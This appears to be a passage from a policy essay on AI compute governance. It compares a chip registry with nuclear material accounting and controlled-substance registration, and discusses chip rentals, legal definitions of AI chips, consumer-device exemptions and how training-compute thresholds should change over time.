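Someone who wants to make a bomb from a plant's uranium normally has to get it out of the plant, and a drug dealer has to get tablets out of the pharmacy. Guards, counts and transfer records all rely on this. The main nuclear exception is secret enrichment, which section 74.33 covers. Misusing chips normally doesn't require moving them, because a customer can use them from another continent.

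Many of the most important users would hardly appear in a registry of chip holders. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Conversely, Google's AI laboratory can't use much of Google's computing power, because the company rents it out or needs it for other things. Regulators would therefore learn little from a registry entry for 1 million Google chips about who was using them to train which models.

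Rented chips can also be rented out again. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. Suppose a company in Texas rents 20,000 chips to a larger cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. In March the developer uses them to answer customers' questions, and in April it starts a prohibited training run. The Texas company still has every chip in the same place, and it may not know the developer's name.

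Sales reports like those in the drug regime might help here, though a count can't. Each company in the chain could report how many chip-hours it supplied and to which company, much as drug distributors report deliveries. If the Texas company reported 14 million chip-hours in April and the larger cloud company could account for only 9 million, the registrar would know whom to ask about the other 5 million. Small rentals could be exempt.

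Separating possession from use in this way is feasible. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, alongside its older estimates of who owns it (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A registrar that can demand records should be able to do better than an outside group working mostly from public information.

Computation is also interchangeable between sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could evade a registry that covers only large clusters by spreading a training run across smaller sites, so governments would also need chip tracking and other ways to detect such runs.

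### Why a chip is more like a tablet than like uranium

Nuclear regulators can use a physical property, enrichment, to distinguish ordinary uranium from dangerous uranium. Most reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, and the strictest American rules for uranium begin at 20%. A laboratory can measure enrichment from a small sample without knowing who owns the uranium or what they intend to do with it.

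An Adderall tablet is legal in the hands of a patient with a prescription and illegal once she sells it to a classmate. Its legality depends on who has it and why, which no laboratory test can determine. The same is true of an AI chip, because the hardware does not change when its user switches from a permitted training run to a prohibited one.

Dual use favors the drug model because a regulator has to know something about the user and the purpose, and the drug regime has procedures for this, such as prescriptions and approved research protocols. Nuclear accounting is mostly a check that the material is where it should be.

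The comparison with tablets fails in one important way. A tablet's effect wears off, while the computation that goes into a model stays in its weights, and a developer can build on it later. Ansari lists several ways to do this, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- further training of an existing model, which may need much less computation than the original run
- transferring abilities from a large model to a new one
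- enlarging a model after its first training run
- using more computation when the finished model answers a question, instead of during training

Several training runs that each stay under the limit can together produce a more capable model. A registrar with perfect records of who rented which chips would see several permitted jobs and might not know that they all contributed to the same model. To count their compute together, the registry would have to record which earlier model each large run started from. Neither nuclear material accounting nor controlled-substance registration keeps a comparable record.

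### Where AI chips end and home computers begin

Even if no physical test can separate good uses of AI chips from bad ones, a registry can try to separate AI chips from the processors in ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten suggests price as a rough guide. An H100 costs $40,000, so a phone or laptop that costs less almost certainly doesn't contain one.

The high price of AI chips should reassure laptop owners, but a price threshold wouldn't work as a legal definition. In Epoch AI's data, the average price is about $12,000 for an H20, $4,000 for a Trainium2 and $2,700 for a Google TPU v5e, which is less than some laptops. The Trainium2 and TPU figures are roughly what Amazon and Google pay their suppliers, not retail prices. A price threshold would also encourage companies to sell the chip cheaply and charge more for the rest of the server.

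Speed is a better test, but it isn't enough alone. An H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, has about 15% of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, together about as powerful as 144,000 H100s. If the law covered only chips at least half as fast as an H100, it would miss all of these, a gap nearly as large as the 150,000 untracked chips in the earlier example. If the threshold were 15%, the law would also cover some gaming cards, which can perform more operations per second than an H20.

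Memory helps to distinguish AI chips from gaming cards, because AI chips use high-bandwidth memory and most gaming cards use a cheaper kind. A law could therefore define an AI chip as one that exceeds a certain speed and has a certain amount of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of that memory, so the registrar could also compare their sales with the number of chips that designers reported. But designers could start building AI chips with ordinary memory, and home computers may eventually use high-bandwidth memory, so the definition would need regular review.

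Plan A exempts consumer devices because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Small chips are worse at training than their speed suggests, because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. Astral Codex Ten adds that the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. So there is little reason to register home computers today.

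Plan A would reconsider if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. But this trigger depends only on the amount of hardware, and better training methods have the same effect as more hardware, since halving the computation a model requires is equivalent to doubling the number of computers.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which implies a much earlier date. If consumer devices benefited fully from that trend, the share of them needed to match today's frontier model would fall from 5–10% to about 0.2–0.4% after three years. If the world had 5 billion phones and computers, that would be around 9 to 19 million devices. The limits on memory and communication would slow this change, but a review of the exemption should still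 consider training methods as well as factory output.

### Limits that go out of date

Unlike the physics of a bomb, AI training methods keep changing, so limits on training go out of date quickly. People who want to revise the limits disagree about whether to raise or lower them.

Belfield expects the limit to rise, so that the rules keep covering only a few of the largest models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the limit.

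These aims soon lead to very different limits, even if both limits start at 10^26 operations. If the computation used for the largest models doubles every six months, a limit that keeps pace with them will reach 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a limit tied to that ability will by then have dropped to about 1.1 × 10^25, which is 1/144 of the first limit.

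Whether the limit should rise or fall depends on what the rule is for. A rising limit makes sense if the main danger comes from models more capable than any before them, and it keeps the number of registrants small. If a certain ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, is dangerous whoever has it, a falling limit makes more sense, but the registry would have to cover smaller holders each year.

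Plan A sets its threshold for holders at a fixed share of the world's AI computing power, so the threshold rises as the total grows. It would have been about 200 H100-equivalents based on Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, compared with about 2,800 in Plan A's story. The rising threshold prevents growth alone from overwhelming the registrar.

A registry could avoid some of the conflict by using two thresholds. Holders above the upper threshold, which would rise over time, would have the full set of duties, while those between the two would only have to register and report transfers. The drug schedules already tier duties in a similar way.

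Someone also has to revise the numbers, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to do so. The panel could give new models a broad set of tests and lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's results with less computation. They warn that the tests are still imprecise, so the limit would need a large safety margin.

The European Union's AI Act shows a possible way to update a threshold. The act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a full vote of the European Parliament, though the act has no formula for deciding when or by how much. The drug regime is the better American precedent because the DEA can add substances to its schedules one at a time. A chip registrar with a similar power could add a new chip model or move an old one to a lower tier.

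A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that researchers may eventually publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that rules for giant clusters would therefore only delay the danger. Nobody knows whether or when this will happen. If it did, regulators would have to lower the limit so far that it covered ordinary computers in millions of homes, where neither the NRC's methods nor the DEA's would be much use.
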